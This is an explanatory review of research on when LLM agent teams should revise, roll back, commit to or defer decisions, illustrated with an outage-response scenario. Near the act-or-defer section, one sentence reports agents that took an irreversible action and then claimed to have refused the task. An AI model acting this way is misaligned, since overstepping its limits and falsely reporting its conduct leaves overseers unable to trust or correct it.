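A cap on the number of revisions guarantees that the loop will end, whatever the agents write. Shrivastava (2026), *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, proves this from the fact that each round adds one to a counter and no other setting can override the limit. The cap doesn't guarantee a correct result, so the last answer may still be wrong.

The best cap on revisions depends on the model and the task. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, raising the cap from four revisions to eight increased DeepSeek V4 Flash's success on exact-length tasks from 41.1% to 70.1%. On tasks that combined a set number of sentences with forbidden words or limits on sentence length, no model gained more than 4 percentage points. The researchers also continued 144 failed runs to as many as 32 revisions, and only 12 succeeded. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 10 of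 its 24 runs, while the other five models together succeeded in 2 of 120.

Shrivastava tested whether stopping a revision loop early could save work. One agent answered questions that required facts from several passages, and another criticised the answers, for up to six rounds. A program measured how much the meaning changed from one draft to the next and stopped the loop after two small changes in a row. On 60 questions, this used 38% fewer tokens than always running six rounds, and the average quality score was almost the same.

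A fuller version added a quality gate, in which a language model scored every draft and the loop stopped when the score no longer rose. The loop stopped after 2.4 rounds on average, but scoring used so many tokens that the total was 129% higher than for the full six rounds, and quality did not improve. Letting the critic decide when to stop saved nothing, because it never approved an answer before the sixth round.

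Keeping the first draft gave the highest average score of any practical policy, 0.700 compared with 0.670 after six rounds, though chance could explain the difference. Choosing the highest-scoring round for each question would have raised the six-round average by 0.115. Some of that gain is probably luck, because the same noisy scores both selected the best round and measured its quality. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, did all the writing, criticism and scoring, and the questions had short answers. A long incident report may gain more from revision.

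Drafts can stop changing because the agents are stuck, so a rule that ends the run at that point can end it without a solution. More than half of the failed runs in the study by Jiang and colleagues ended in three identical drafts, and this rule would have stopped them with the problem unsolved. The rule can also miss agents that alternate between drafts, because each draft differs from the one before. An orchestrator should compare each diagnosis with all the earlier ones, and treat a stable diagnosis as unresolved until a separate test supports it.

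### Limiting how often a belief can be withdrawn

A cap on rounds applies regardless of what changed in each one. In *Agentic Interpretation*, Mitchell and Wang (2026) instead limit how often recorded beliefs can change. They designed their framework for analysing software, but its method also fits a diagnosis. The framework divides a question into claims and records the evidence for and against each one as absent, weak or strong. When the assessment of a claim changes, a program adds related claims to a list for rechecking. The analysis ends when the list is empty.

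In the basic version, the recorded strength of evidence can rise but never fall. Each claim has one rating for supporting evidence and one for opposing evidence. Each rating can rise twice, from absent to weak and from weak to strong, so a claim's assessment can change at most four times. If one claim is that the database is at fault and another is that the network is, their assessments can change at most eight times in total. Each change adds a finite number of items to the list, so the list must eventually empty. The number of claims also needs a limit, or agents could prolong the analysis indefinitely by adding new ones.

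This version always ends, but agents can't withdraw a mistaken rating. If the investigator misreads a log and records strong evidence against a network fault, that rating stays even after someone discovers the error. Mitchell and Wang propose two ways to let agents withdraw ratings while still guaranteeing that the process ends.

Bounded replacement sets a fixed limit on how many times agents can add claims, retract them or lower their ratings. If the outage team can lower the rating of each of its two claims three times, there can be at most six reductions. Each claim's rating can rise at most four times before the first reduction and four more times after each one, so there can be at most 2 × (4 + 3 × 4) = 32 rises. The process must therefore end, though it may take longer than in the basic version.

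Epoch-wise retraction separates collecting evidence from withdrawing it. During an epoch, ratings can only rise. When the list is empty, the program lowers the ratings that were wrong, removes any bad claims, records its reasons and starts a new epoch. The outage team, for example, could finish reading one batch of logs, correct its record and begin the next batch. Each epoch ends for the same reason the basic version does, but the number of epochs needs a separate limit.

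Mitchell and Wang have not yet built or tested the framework. Their proof also does not show that the final assessment is right. Agents that consistently misjudge the evidence can reach a stable but wrong conclusion, and the result may depend on the order in which they check the claims.

Both limits on retraction can also delay or prevent a correct revision. With epochs, the agents may have to finish the current batch before acting on a decisive finding that exposes an earlier error. With a fixed allowance, three false alarms could use up every reduction and leave the team unable to withdraw a rating when it has good reason to. An orchestrator that reaches either limit should give an engineer the evidence for both diagnoses rather than present the one it held last as its conclusion.

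## Which decisions should stay final or be postponed?

A cap on revisions treats all decisions alike, including a diagnosis that an orchestrator can rewrite at any time and an email that nobody can recall once it is sent. The outage team should therefore be much slower to send the email than to settle on a diagnosis. How long it should wait depends on what it would take to undo the action, how much later work needs a settled answer, and how good the evidence is.

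### Four classes of action

Zhai and colleagues classify actions by what they do to the world state.

| Class | Meaning | Example in the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | It changes nothing outside the agent | Reading the database log |
| Reversible | A second action undoes it exactly | Turning on a maintenance page, then turning it off |
| Compensable | Nothing undoes it exactly, but another action can make the result acceptable | Emailing customers, then sending a correction |
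| Irreversible | There is no remedy, or the remedy costs too much | Deleting the only copy of the order records |

Programmers also use "idempotent" for some actions that do change things, such as setting a switch to "on" twice, but here the term covers only actions like reading and searching.

The principle that flexibility is bounded by reversibility follows from these definitions. If a revision conflicts with an idempotent action, the agent has nothing to undo. If it conflicts with a reversible action, the agent only has to perform the inverse, which usually takes little effort. A compensable action carries a penalty that no planner can avoid once the agent has acted, and an irreversible action makes it impossible to satisfy the new requirements in full. Developers can make revisions easier by changing the tools. For example, if the reporter's emails wait in an outbox for ten minutes,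 sending one is reversible during that time.

Zhai and colleagues also calculate a reversibility ratio, the share of a task's available tools that are idempotent or reversible. They infer that a run of n steps will contain, on average, at least (1 − ratio) × n actions that are neither idempotent nor reversible. This holds only if the agent uses its tools for such actions at least as often as its other tools. An investigator may read logs a hundred times for every email the reporter sends, so the ratio is a rough guide at best.

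An action may also be less reversible than it seems. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A database restart fails the first requirement because it drops open connections and clears memory that may hold evidence about the fault.

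Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 that change something, they judged that only 31 allow the previous state to be restored exactly, and they put 115 in the least reversible class. These labels are uncertain. When one of them reviewed 148 of the labels with AI assistance, only 75 matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 moved to a less reversible class. Their software puts any tool it does not recognise in the least reversible class. This is a sensible default for an outage team too.

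An action can also become harder to undo over time. In their tests, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the agent's starting point but erased edits someone else had made since. Merging the two versions kept later edits to separate paragraphs but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. The outage team would face the same problem if it switched the shop to a standby database and then switched back after the standby had taken new orders.

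### Rolling back to the earliest conflict

When a revision arrives partway through a task, Zhai and colleagues' method looks for the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new requirements. It cuts the agent's context back to just before that action, undoes or compensates for the changes made from that action onward, and lets the agent plan again.

Say the outage team has taken these six steps when the diagnosis changes to the network:

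1. Read the alerts.
2. Read the database log.
3. Turn on a maintenance page.
4. Email customers that the database failed.
5. Check the standby database.
6. Switch the shop to the standby.

The email is the earliest conflict, so under the rule the pipeline keeps the first three steps, sends a correction, switches the shop back and continues from there. A full restart would discard all six steps.

Zhai and colleagues prove that this rollback point is the cheapest under three assumptions:

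- The history up to a given step fits the new requirements if and only if every compensable or irreversible action in it still does.
- Rolling back further never makes compensation cheaper.
- Rolling back further never wastes less work.

The first assumption rules out stopping at any point after the email, because the history would still contain a conflict. The other two imply that going back further than necessary can't reduce the work. Going back to the latest acceptable point, just before the email, therefore takes no more work than going back to any other acceptable point.

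The proof covers only rewinding to points on a single timeline. If the reporter had also emailed a supplier about something unrelated after step 4, the rule would compensate for that email too, even though a dependency graph would show that this was unnecessary. The rule therefore finds the rewind point that requires the least work, but a selective revision may require less.

For a diagnosis, the rule can also fail to go back far enough. The team adopted the database theory before it emailed anyone, so a context cut back to step 3 may still include the claim that the database is down. The cut would also remove later evidence, including the dropped connections that overturned the theory. An orchestrator should instead return to the point where the team adopted the diagnosis and keep the later observations.

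Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on StreamBench, a set of simulated tasks in event planning, travel and report publishing, each with 12 to 15 steps. Partway through, a user changed the request in a way that contradicted the first compensable action the agent had taken. Another language model scored the results from 1 to 5. The table shows averages over 144 runs per method with DeepSeek-V3.

| Response to the change | Quality | Completed steps discarded | Tokens |
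|---|---|---|---|
| Know about it from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,100 |
| Roll back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Restart from the beginning | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Add it to the request and carry on | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

Rolling back discarded 14.6 times fewer steps than restarting, and the difference in quality was small enough to be due to chance. It used 17% more tokens than a restart, so it did not reduce computation. The more useful benefit was that it left fewer actions to undo or compensate for, an average of 0.78 per run compared with 3.44. Rolling back helped most when the user narrowed the request, raising quality from 1.92 to 2.72. When the user only added a requirement, it was no better than carrying on.

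These results are weak evidence about diagnosis. The tools were simulated and came with correct labels, so the agent never had to find out whether an action was reversible. The revisions were also direct instructions from a user, such as a request for an outdoor barbecue instead of an indoor dinner, so the agent had no reason to doubt them. In diagnosis, a strange network log may be misleading, and the team may have to revise its conclusion again.

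### Recovery in everyday use

*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) reviewed public evidence on 50 systems for running agents. Twelve were research systems. The other 38 were in wider use and included 26 coding harnesses, which are programs that run a model in a loop and carry out its tool calls on a user's files. For each of these 38, Hapuarachchi looked for reports of people using a recovery feature in real work and recorded what happened.

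| Feature | Reports | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a saved checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Rollback or undo | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Logs of what the agent did | 25 | 7 |
| All eight features studied | 128 | 19 |

Of the remaining 109 reports, 54 described partial recovery, 45 described failure and 10 were unclear. Some of the failures came from an undo command that covered the wrong set of changes. In the coding tool Aider, a user who undid a bad edit also lost their own unsaved changes. In Kilo Code, another coding tool, the revert command undid the main agent's edits but left those of its sub-agents. Teams that rely on rollback should therefore test it across all their agents, since each may have made changes.

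None of the 38 systems could compensate for an agent's external actions. Compensation had been tested in three of the research systems, but only on benchmarks. For now, an outage team would have to build its own procedure for correcting a mistaken email.

The share of full recoveries, 19 in 128, doesn't measure how often recovery succeeds, because people rarely file an issue to say that the undo command worked. For 98 of the reports, the only evidence from users was issues on GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. Suppose undo succeeds in 9,900 of 10,000 uses, and users report 14 of the 100 failures but only one success. Only one in 15 public reports would then describe a success, the same figure as for rollback, even though the command works 99% of the time.

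The count also includes at most one outcome per feature per system, however many people use it. Language models did the initial coding, and Hapuarachchi alone then checked every final label. The review is good evidence that recovery features can fail in ways benchmarks miss, but it provides no way to calculate how often they fail.

Wang and colleagues, who traced the 95 failed runs, warn that restoring an agent can cause new harm, because the agent may repeat an action it has already completed, such as a payment. Ordinary software prevents this by attaching a key to each request so that the receiving system can recognise a duplicate. But a language model writes the request again from scratch, so a key calculated from the new wording may not match the first one. The orchestrator should keep its record of completed outside actions where a rollback won't erase it.

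### How far ahead to commit

If actions can't be undone reliably, an agent could plan only as far as the facts it knows allow. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with bolder planning. The cautious agents relied only on facts they had been told or had observed, and took a short step towards an intermediate goal before observing again. The bold agents guessed the missing facts, planned all the way to the goal, and replanned only when an action failed.

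In one test of 100 problems, an agent had to find a coin among nine rooms without knowing how the rooms connected. In some runs, the bold agents received statistics such as "83% of the time, room 3 is to the west of room 8". A second test involved moving household objects, where common sense offered some guidance. The researchers had each language model write the plan directly and, separately, write a formal description from which a conventional program worked out the plan.

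Bold and cautious agents succeeded about equally often. In the coin problems, cautious agents had far fewer failed attempts. Without the statistics, bold agents needed about as many model calls as cautious ones, so they gained little from their extra failed attempts. With the statistics, they needed about 40% fewer calls. The pattern was less consistent in the household test, where cautious agents that wrote formal descriptions failed more often than bold ones.

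The bold agents that wrote formal descriptions treated the statistics nearly as facts. They used the more probable connections more often, but a formal description couldn't express a probability such as 83%, so they recorded likely connections as certain. The triage agent loses the same kind of information when it writes "the database is down". The risk of error grows with the length of the plan. If a route depends on five independent connections, each with a probability of 0.83, the chance that all five exist is 0.83⁵, or about 0.39.

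The statistics came from the test problems themselves, so they were perfectly accurate. Huang and colleagues did not test misleading ones. Cautious agents never received the statistics, so the 40% saving reflects better information as well as bolder planning. A failed attempt was also harmless, because the simulator rejected the impossible move and changed nothing. But in an outage, a command based on a wrong guess may run without error and take down a healthy server.

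Huang and colleagues recommend bold plans when background knowledge is reliable and failures have minor consequences, and cautious plans when failures have serious consequences or are hard to reverse. They also tried starting with bold plans and switching to cautious ones after a set number of failures. For agents that planned directly, this reduced failed attempts and needed only about as many model calls as bold planning. An outage team should probably choose between bold and cautious planning for each action instead of for each agent. The investigator can plan a long series of log searches based on a guess, while the repair agent should plan one change at a time.

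### Choices that other agents build on

Some choices, such as what to call each server, are worth settling early even if they are imperfect. If the investigator and the repair agent use different names for the same server, a correct diagnosis can still lead to a repair on the wrong machine. Any consistent set of names would work, so changing them later would gain little and could confuse every agent that has already used them.

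Software development has examples of what happens without such agreements. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), the coding system Kimi Code gave one sub-agent the code and another the tests without fully describing how the two should fit together. The first combined test run had nine failures. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), two agents had separate requirements for the same code. A single agent with both requirements succeeded more often than the pair in all seven combinations of model and software. Letting the pair exchange messages helped only slightly. Having them work in sequence or agree explicitly on who owned which part closed much of the gap.

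Changing an interface after others have started to use it can do even more damage. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) changed helper functions from Django, a widely used web framework, while an agent wrote code that called them. Each piece of code worked alone, but the combination failed in 105 of 108 runs. When the agent first received an accurate message describing the change, 89 of 108 runs succeeded.

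Xia and colleagues designed these tasks to cause conflicts, so the 97% failure rate does not apply to ordinary work. When they used pairs of real changes that developers had already reviewed and merged, only one of 834 runs showed a conflict, though review had probably removed most conflicts beforehand. The experiment still shows that an agent can often cope with a changed interface if someone tells it about the change.

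An interface can therefore be fixed by default and still allow exceptions. In *AECP* (2026), a protocol for teams of coding agents, one agent declares an interface before writing the code behind it, and others start building on that declaration. If the interface later changes, the software uses its record of dependencies to find the affected agents and requires them to check the new version before they finish. The outage team could treat the format of its diagnosis the same way, keeping it fixed by default while the probabilities inside it change freely.

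Besides avoiding changes to a plan that others rely on, making a decision final saves the time spent reviewing it. If each review of the diagnosis stops repairs for two minutes and the team holds one every ten minutes, it spends a fifth of the outage waiting. Some operations also need to finish once they start. Stopping a restore from backup halfway may leave the shop without a usable database, so the orchestrator should normally let it finish even if the diagnosis changes, unless continuing would destroy data.

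### A million steps without going back

A system may not need to revise its decisions if every step is reliable enough. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The puzzle requires moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made every one correctly.

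MAKER gives each move to a separate agent, along with the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It samples each move several times and accepts an answer once it leads every other by k votes. It discards replies that are too long or badly formatted, since these are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. The accepted move is final, and the next agent starts from the resulting position.

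If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of accepting the right move is:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

With p at 0.998, a system that takes the first answer at every step has essentially no chance of finishing without an error. Requiring the chosen answer to lead by two votes raises that chance to about 1.5%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to about 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

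Voting until one answer leads by a set number of votes works only when each vote has a better than 50% chance of being right and errors are mostly independent. If the right answer gets only 40% of votes on some step, requiring a larger lead makes a mistake more likely. A lead of three votes selects the right answer 23% of the time, and a lead of ten selects it 2% of the time.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, another puzzle, where two rows of pieces swap places. Most moves were easy, but on a few, the model o4-mini was wrong more than half the time. Their method, also called LEAD, has the model produce one move at a time while the votes agree. When the votes disagree, the model works out the next eight moves several times, and these longer attempts are used to vote on the current move.

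| Pieces on each side | Success with voting alone | Success with LEAD |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 0% | 76% |

LEAD doesn't take back accepted moves either. It improves a doubtful choice before accepting it, much as DeepRewind's gate does for research conclusions. Both puzzle experiments therefore support putting more effort into a decision before making it final, but only at the steps that need it.

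A diagnosis differs from these puzzles in several ways. The researchers gave the models the winning strategy in advance, so no agent had to discover what the problem was, and the correct move always depended only on the current position. Anchan and Sen (2026) point out in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* that MAKER also has the advantage of passing on the state of the task. In their mathematical model, each handoff can lose information. At their illustrative loss of 0.02 on a logarithmic scale, or about a 2% chance of failure per handoff, only 14% of runs would survive 100 handoffs. Nobody can write down the complete state of a failing shop, whereas the position of 20 disks fits easily in a message.

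The outage team can still use MAKER's approach for routine work, such as copying server names or converting timestamps. Several agents can vote on each result, and there is then no reason to reopen it. Voting would help much less with the diagnosis, because agents that read the same alerts tend to make the same mistakes.

### When is there enough evidence to act?

For decisions between these extremes, the orchestrator needs a rule for when to stop gathering evidence. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), three language models discussed multiple-choice questions for up to four rounds. After each round, the system either acted on the leading answer or continued. If it still had too little evidence after the fourth round, it left the question to a person.

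The system decides whether to act using two numbers, the average probability the models give the leading answer and the margin between that and the next answer's average. It finds past discussions with similar numbers and calculates how often their leading answers were right. From that rate it subtracts one amount because the past cases differ from the current one and another because the sample is limited. It acts only if this cautious estimate of accuracy reaches a threshold.

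The threshold comes from a wrong-action budget, which is the largest share of all cases in which the user will accept a wrong action by the system. With a budget of 0.10, the system reserves 0.03 for the chance that its statistical estimate fails and 0.02 for information lost in the two-number summary. That leaves 0.05, so the estimate must reach 0.95.

This requires a lot of data. Under the settings in the experiments, the allowance for limited samples is about 0.077 with 512 similar cases. Even if the leading answer had been right in all 512, the estimate could not exceed 0.923, so the system would never act on a budget of 0.10. To act, it would need about 1,200 similar cases in which the leading answer was always right. Few teams have diagnosed close to that many comparable outages.

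The main experiments used larger budgets, from 0.22 to 0.38 on the four benchmarks with more data or easier questions. On these benchmarks, the system acted on 28% to 84% of questions, and 89% to 97% of the answers it acted on were right. It used only 9% to 12% of each budget, which suggests the estimates were very conservative. On a harder benchmark with 756 questions, it acted in only two of ten repetitions.

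A simple confidence threshold did about as well as the more elaborate rule once the researchers tuned it on each task to act equally often. The more elaborate rule lets users state an acceptable risk in advance. But its guarantee holds only if new cases resemble past ones and the two-number summary omits little that matters, and both conditions could fail in a new kind of outage.

The rule also counts every wrong action equally. An outage team needs a different threshold for each action, and a simple calculation can supply one. Let q be the probability that the diagnosis is right, L the harm from acting on a wrong one, and D the cost of waiting for a test that would settle the question. Acting now has an expected loss of (1 − q) × L, so it is better than waiting when:

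q > 1 − D / L

The software should apply this check before the tool call, because *AgentAbstain* reports agents that took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused the task.

### Sorting the outage team's decisions

The team can use these considerations to decide how to treat each choice before anyone acts on the triage agent's diagnosis.

| Decision | If it turns out to be wrong | Treatment |
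|---|---|---|
| Server names and message format | Mildly inconvenient | Settle at the start |
| Which logs to read first | Some lost time | Act at once |
| The cause of the outage | Repairs go to the wrong place | Keep open |
| Restarting the database | Lost connections and evidence | Require a check first |
| Telling customers the database failed | Only a correction is possible | Delay |
| Deleting old order records to free disk space | No remedy without a backup | Leave to an engineer |

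The diagnosis should stay open while the repair is under way, because the result of the repair is itself evidence.

If a mistaken restart is four times as harmful as waiting for a test, the repair agent should restart only when the probability of a database fault is above 0.75. The first diagnosis falls slightly short of that. A log twice as likely under a database fault as otherwise would raise the probability to 0.82 and justify the restart. The agent should first save the logs and the list of open connections. It could also treat the repair as a trial, as in STRATUS, a system that *POLAR* (2026) describes. STRATUS carries out repairs in limited batches and saves a checkpoint before each one, and a separate agent undoes any batch that fails a severity check. An undo agent could reverse a changed setting, but it could not bring back connections that a restart had dropped.

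If orders are still down after the restart, the orchestrator should lower the probability of a database fault. If orders resume after a restart in 80% of database faults and 20% of network faults, a failed restart would lower that probability from 0.82 to 0.54, which is too low to justify a second restart.

The notice explaining the cause to customers can wait longest, because the reporter can meanwhile tell them only that the shop is investigating a problem with orders. If naming the wrong cause would do 20 units of harm and delaying the explanation would do only 0.5, the probability threshold for naming a cause is 0.975. Even a successful restart would raise the probability of a database fault only to 0.95, so the reporter should hold the explanation until another independent test supports it.

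## Do revisable designs make multi-agent systems more reliable?

A team of agents that can reopen its decisions usually does more work than one that can't. It makes more model calls, reads more sources and often has extra agents to check the others. If it gets better results, the cause may be the ability to revise or simply the extra work.

### What a fair test needs

To test whether the outage team should be able to reopen its diagnosis, an engineer could replay 200 past outages with two versions of the team that differ only in this ability. Both should use the same language model and have the same budget. If the revisable version makes ten extra calls per outage, the other version should get ten extra calls too, perhaps to read more logs before its first diagnosis. A single agent with the same total budget should also diagnose the 200 outages, because a revisable team can do better than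 one that can't reopen its diagnosis and still do worse than a single agent.

The engineer should count the diagnoses that revision corrects separately from those it spoils. If revision raises the number of right diagnoses from 140 to 150, it may have corrected 10 and spoiled none, or corrected 40 and spoiled 30. In the second case, the gain would disappear if the break rate, the share of initially right diagnoses that revision spoils, rose from 21% to 29%.

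The system also must not use the right answer to decide when to revise, which some early studies of self-correction allowed. Developers can use an answer key in training, as long as the system has no access to one during the test.

The main experiments on revisable teams each miss at least one of these conditions.

### Backtracking in ReAgent

*ReAgent* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that answers questions requiring several facts. In one example, the team has to find the US state that hosted the 1984 Summer Olympics and whose capital is smaller than its largest city. One agent splits the question into parts, another searches for evidence, another checks the evidence for contradictions, and another assembles the answer. The system saves each agent's state at checkpoints.

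In local backtracking, a single agent returns to an earlier checkpoint. For example, if the checking agent finds two populations for Sacramento, 508,000 and 1.5 million, it goes back and discards the less reliable figure. In global backtracking, a supervisor handles contradictions that involve several agents. It finds the smallest set of claims that can't all be true, returns every agent to a checkpoint before the conflict, and discards everything they have added since. If a source gives Los Angeles as California's capital, the supervisor rolls back the whole team. Another agent then challenges the false claim so that the next search doesn't bring it back.

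The researchers used GPT-4o for every agent in ReAgent and tested the system on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. ReAgent's answer exactly matched the expected one on 57.1% of questions, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4o alone. It beat the best rival agent system using GPT-4o by only 2.7 percentage points. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, scored 56.1% on its own.

To measure the effect of backtracking, Zhao and colleagues compared four versions on one of the benchmarks, HotpotQA.

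| Version | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| No backtracking | 38.1% | 35.2% |
| Global backtracking only | 42.7% | 37.2% |
| Local backtracking only | 59.7% | 50.5% |
| Both | 63.0% | 55.2% |

Backtracking appears to add about 25 points for GPT-4o and 20 for DeepSeek-V3. But both scores without backtracking are identical to those of the models alone in the paper's main results, so the "no backtracking" version was probably just a model answering alone. The paper, however, describes it as the same system with backtracking disabled. If it was a model alone, the gain also includes the effects of splitting up the question, searching and checking. Splitting the question into three sub-questions instead of one raised GPT-4o's score by 16.1 points.

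ReAgent also made far more calls than GPT-4o alone, averaging 29 per question to GPT-4o's one. It wrote about 1,920 tokens per question, while GPT-4o wrote about five, enough for a short answer but not for any reasoning. ReAgent cost about four times as much to run. The experiment didn't include a version of the team that made 29 calls without being able to backtrack, so it can't separate the effect of backtracking from the effect of the extra calls.

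The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the whole system than for backtracking. Comparing local backtracking alone with local and global backtracking together is cleaner, since both versions include the team. Global backtracking added 3.3 points with GPT-4o and 4.7 with DeepSeek-V3, though some of this gain may also come from extra calls.

One of the paper's examples shows how backtracking can help. The task was to name the University of Kansas's fight song. In a rival system, two agents chose "I'm a Jayhawk", a third found no answer, and their manager accepted the majority's choice. ReAgent found two candidate songs, detected the conflict and compared the sources again. It settled on "Kansas Song" because one source stated that the university had adopted it as its official fight song in 1928.

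### Interrupting a wrong answer

A team may need less backtracking if its agents can correct an error before others build on it. In most debates between language models, an agent writes a complete message before anyone responds. In *Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate*, Kimura, Fukuda and colleagues (2026) had agents reveal their messages one sentence at a time. After each sentence, the listeners chose whether to interrupt and rated the urgency from 0 to 9. The agent with the most urgent interruption spoke next, and the system discarded the rest of the original message.

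In the outage team, the triage agent might begin with "The database is down." The investigator could reply that local queries run at normal speed before the triage agent writes three more paragraphs about repairing the database.

The researchers had three copies of Llama 3.1 8B debate 1,000 multiple-choice questions. They controlled the mix of right and wrong first answers, which they took from the model's own earlier attempts. Each debate ended after about 500 tokens of public messages, and the majority answer became the group's answer.

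| Type of debate | Correct when two agents start wrong | Correct when one agent starts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed speaking order | 37.2% | 68.7% |
| Most urgent speaker next, no interruptions | 43.7% | 73.8% |
| Most urgent speaker next, with interruptions | 49.5% | 79.2% |

These results give approximate fix and break rates for the team. The interruptible debate reached the right answer in 49.5% of cases where two agents started wrong, and lost a correct majority in 20.8% of cases where two started right. With a fixed speaking order, these rates were 37.2% and 31.3%.

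By the net-gain formula, interruptible debate is better than an immediate vote only if fewer than about 70% of divided teams start with a correct majority. For debate with a fixed speaking order, the threshold is about 54%. This calculation assumes that two wrong agents give the same wrong answer, which may not always hold. Still, a team whose majority is usually right may do better with an immediate vote.

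The study had no single-agent baseline. Kimura and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in two or three of five attempts, so a fresh attempt might be right about half the time, which is roughly as good as the interruptible debate's result when two agents started wrong. Computation was also unequal, because only public messages counted towards the limit. Agents also wrote private plans after every revealed sentence, and they did this more often in interruptible debates.

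When two agents started with wrong answers, 15.2% of interruptions improved a listener's answer and 7.1% made one worse. But timing mattered, because in debates that had already used 300 to 349 tokens, agents who interrupted with a wrong answer were more likely to persuade a listener than those who interrupted with a right one. These results support giving the investigator an early chance to object, but not an unlimited right to interrupt.

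### Structured discussion

In *From Debate to Deliberation*, Prakash (2026) tested a more formal kind of discussion called Deliberative Collective Intelligence (DCI). One agent defines the problem, a second proposes options, a third looks for weaknesses, and a fourth combines the results. The agents first form their views separately, then label each contribution as one of 14 types, such as a proposal, a challenge or a change of position. Every session ends with a decision, the unresolved objections, a minority report, and conditions for reopening the decision. The outage team would need much the same information to keep its diagnosis revisable.

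All the systems used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a newer Gemini model scored their answers from 1 to 10 without being told which system wrote each one.

| System | All 45 tasks | Five tasks with late evidence | Five routine tasks | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 8.84 | 9.60 | 7.88 | 3,809 |
| Four agents, best answer selected | 8.78 | 9.26 | 8.86 | 31,987 |
| DCI | 8.24 | 9.24 | 5.39 | 237,565 |
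| Unstructured debate | 7.75 | 8.45 | 8.58 | 9,458 |

On the 40 non-routine tasks, DCI scored 0.95 points higher than unstructured debate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 1.54. On all 45 tasks, the lead was 0.49 points, which could be due to chance. DCI used about 25 times as many tokens as unstructured debate and 62 times as many as a single agent.

The single agent still did better overall. It also leads if we exclude the routine tasks, where DCI did worst. The averages on the other 40 tasks work out at about 8.96 for the single agent and 8.60 for DCI. DCI did better only on five tasks that required combining information from several perspectives, where it scored 9.56 to the single agent's 9.25.

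The tasks with late evidence most resemble the outage, because new information arrives after the system has made a first assessment. Structure seems to have helped the debating agents, but the single agent scored higher still. Its job may have been easier, since it could compare the new information with its first assessment without passing either through other agents. The ranking is uncertain because there were only five tasks.

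Prakash also removed parts of DCI, such as the specialised roles and the labels, and the average scores didn't fall. Those tests covered only 25 tasks, too few to show which parts matter. Every DCI decision came with conditions for reopening it, while the other systems produced none. But Prakash didn't test whether those conditions helped anyone correct a wrong decision.

### Training an agent to start again

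Rules and roles are meant to change a model's behavior through its instructions. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) instead trained an agent to abandon unhelpful work. Their system has a planner that gives instructions and a solver that carries them out, and they tested it on mathematics.

An earlier training method had produced a lazy solver that often left steps blank or repeated what the planner had written, so the pair worked almost like a single agent. One cause was that the method divided the learning signal by the number of turns. Each turn had a weight of 1/2 in a two-turn solution but only 1/4 in a four-turn solution, so training tended to favour short exchanges in which the solver did little. An investigator that behaved this way would repeat the triage agent's diagnosis instead of checking it.

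Zhang and colleagues removed this division and rewarded steps that influenced what came next. They also taught the solver to write a restart marker as a signal to discard its earlier work, gather the planner's instructions and try again.

The training software judged whether each restart was useful by hiding the solver's work from before the restart and measuring how the probability of the final answer changed. The restart earned a reward of 1 if hiding that work made a right answer more probable or a wrong answer less probable, and −1 if it had the opposite effect. Training therefore used the right answers, but the solver did not have them when it decided to restart during the tests.

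With a 7-billion-parameter model, the new method averaged 58.4% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.1% for a trained single agent and 52.0% for a team trained with the earlier method. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the new method again did best, at 62.5% compared with 58.1% for the single agent. These scores are for one attempt by each system, but a team's attempt includes several exchanges, so the comparison does not hold computation equal.

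On four of the benchmarks, the researchers removed one part of the method at a time from the smaller model:

| System | Average on four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% |
| Without restarts | 47.2% |
| Without the reward for influential steps | 43.6% |
| With the division by turns restored | 45.0% |
| Trained single agent | 46.2% |

Removing restarts reduced performance the least, but it still eliminated about three-quarters of the team's lead over the single agent. The estimate is rough because two of the benchmarks are small. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 3.3-point difference between the versions with and without restarts is one problem.

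In a simpler approach, Zhang and colleagues took a team trained with the earlier method and changed only the solver's instructions, allowing it to discard previous answers. This matched or improved accuracy on eight benchmarks, with gains of about 8% on two of them. An outage team could try such an instruction without training a model.

A restart keeps the instructions the planner has added along the way and removes the solver's old mistakes from its context. The solver therefore has more guidance than at first, but no new facts about the problem.

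### Replanning on live websites

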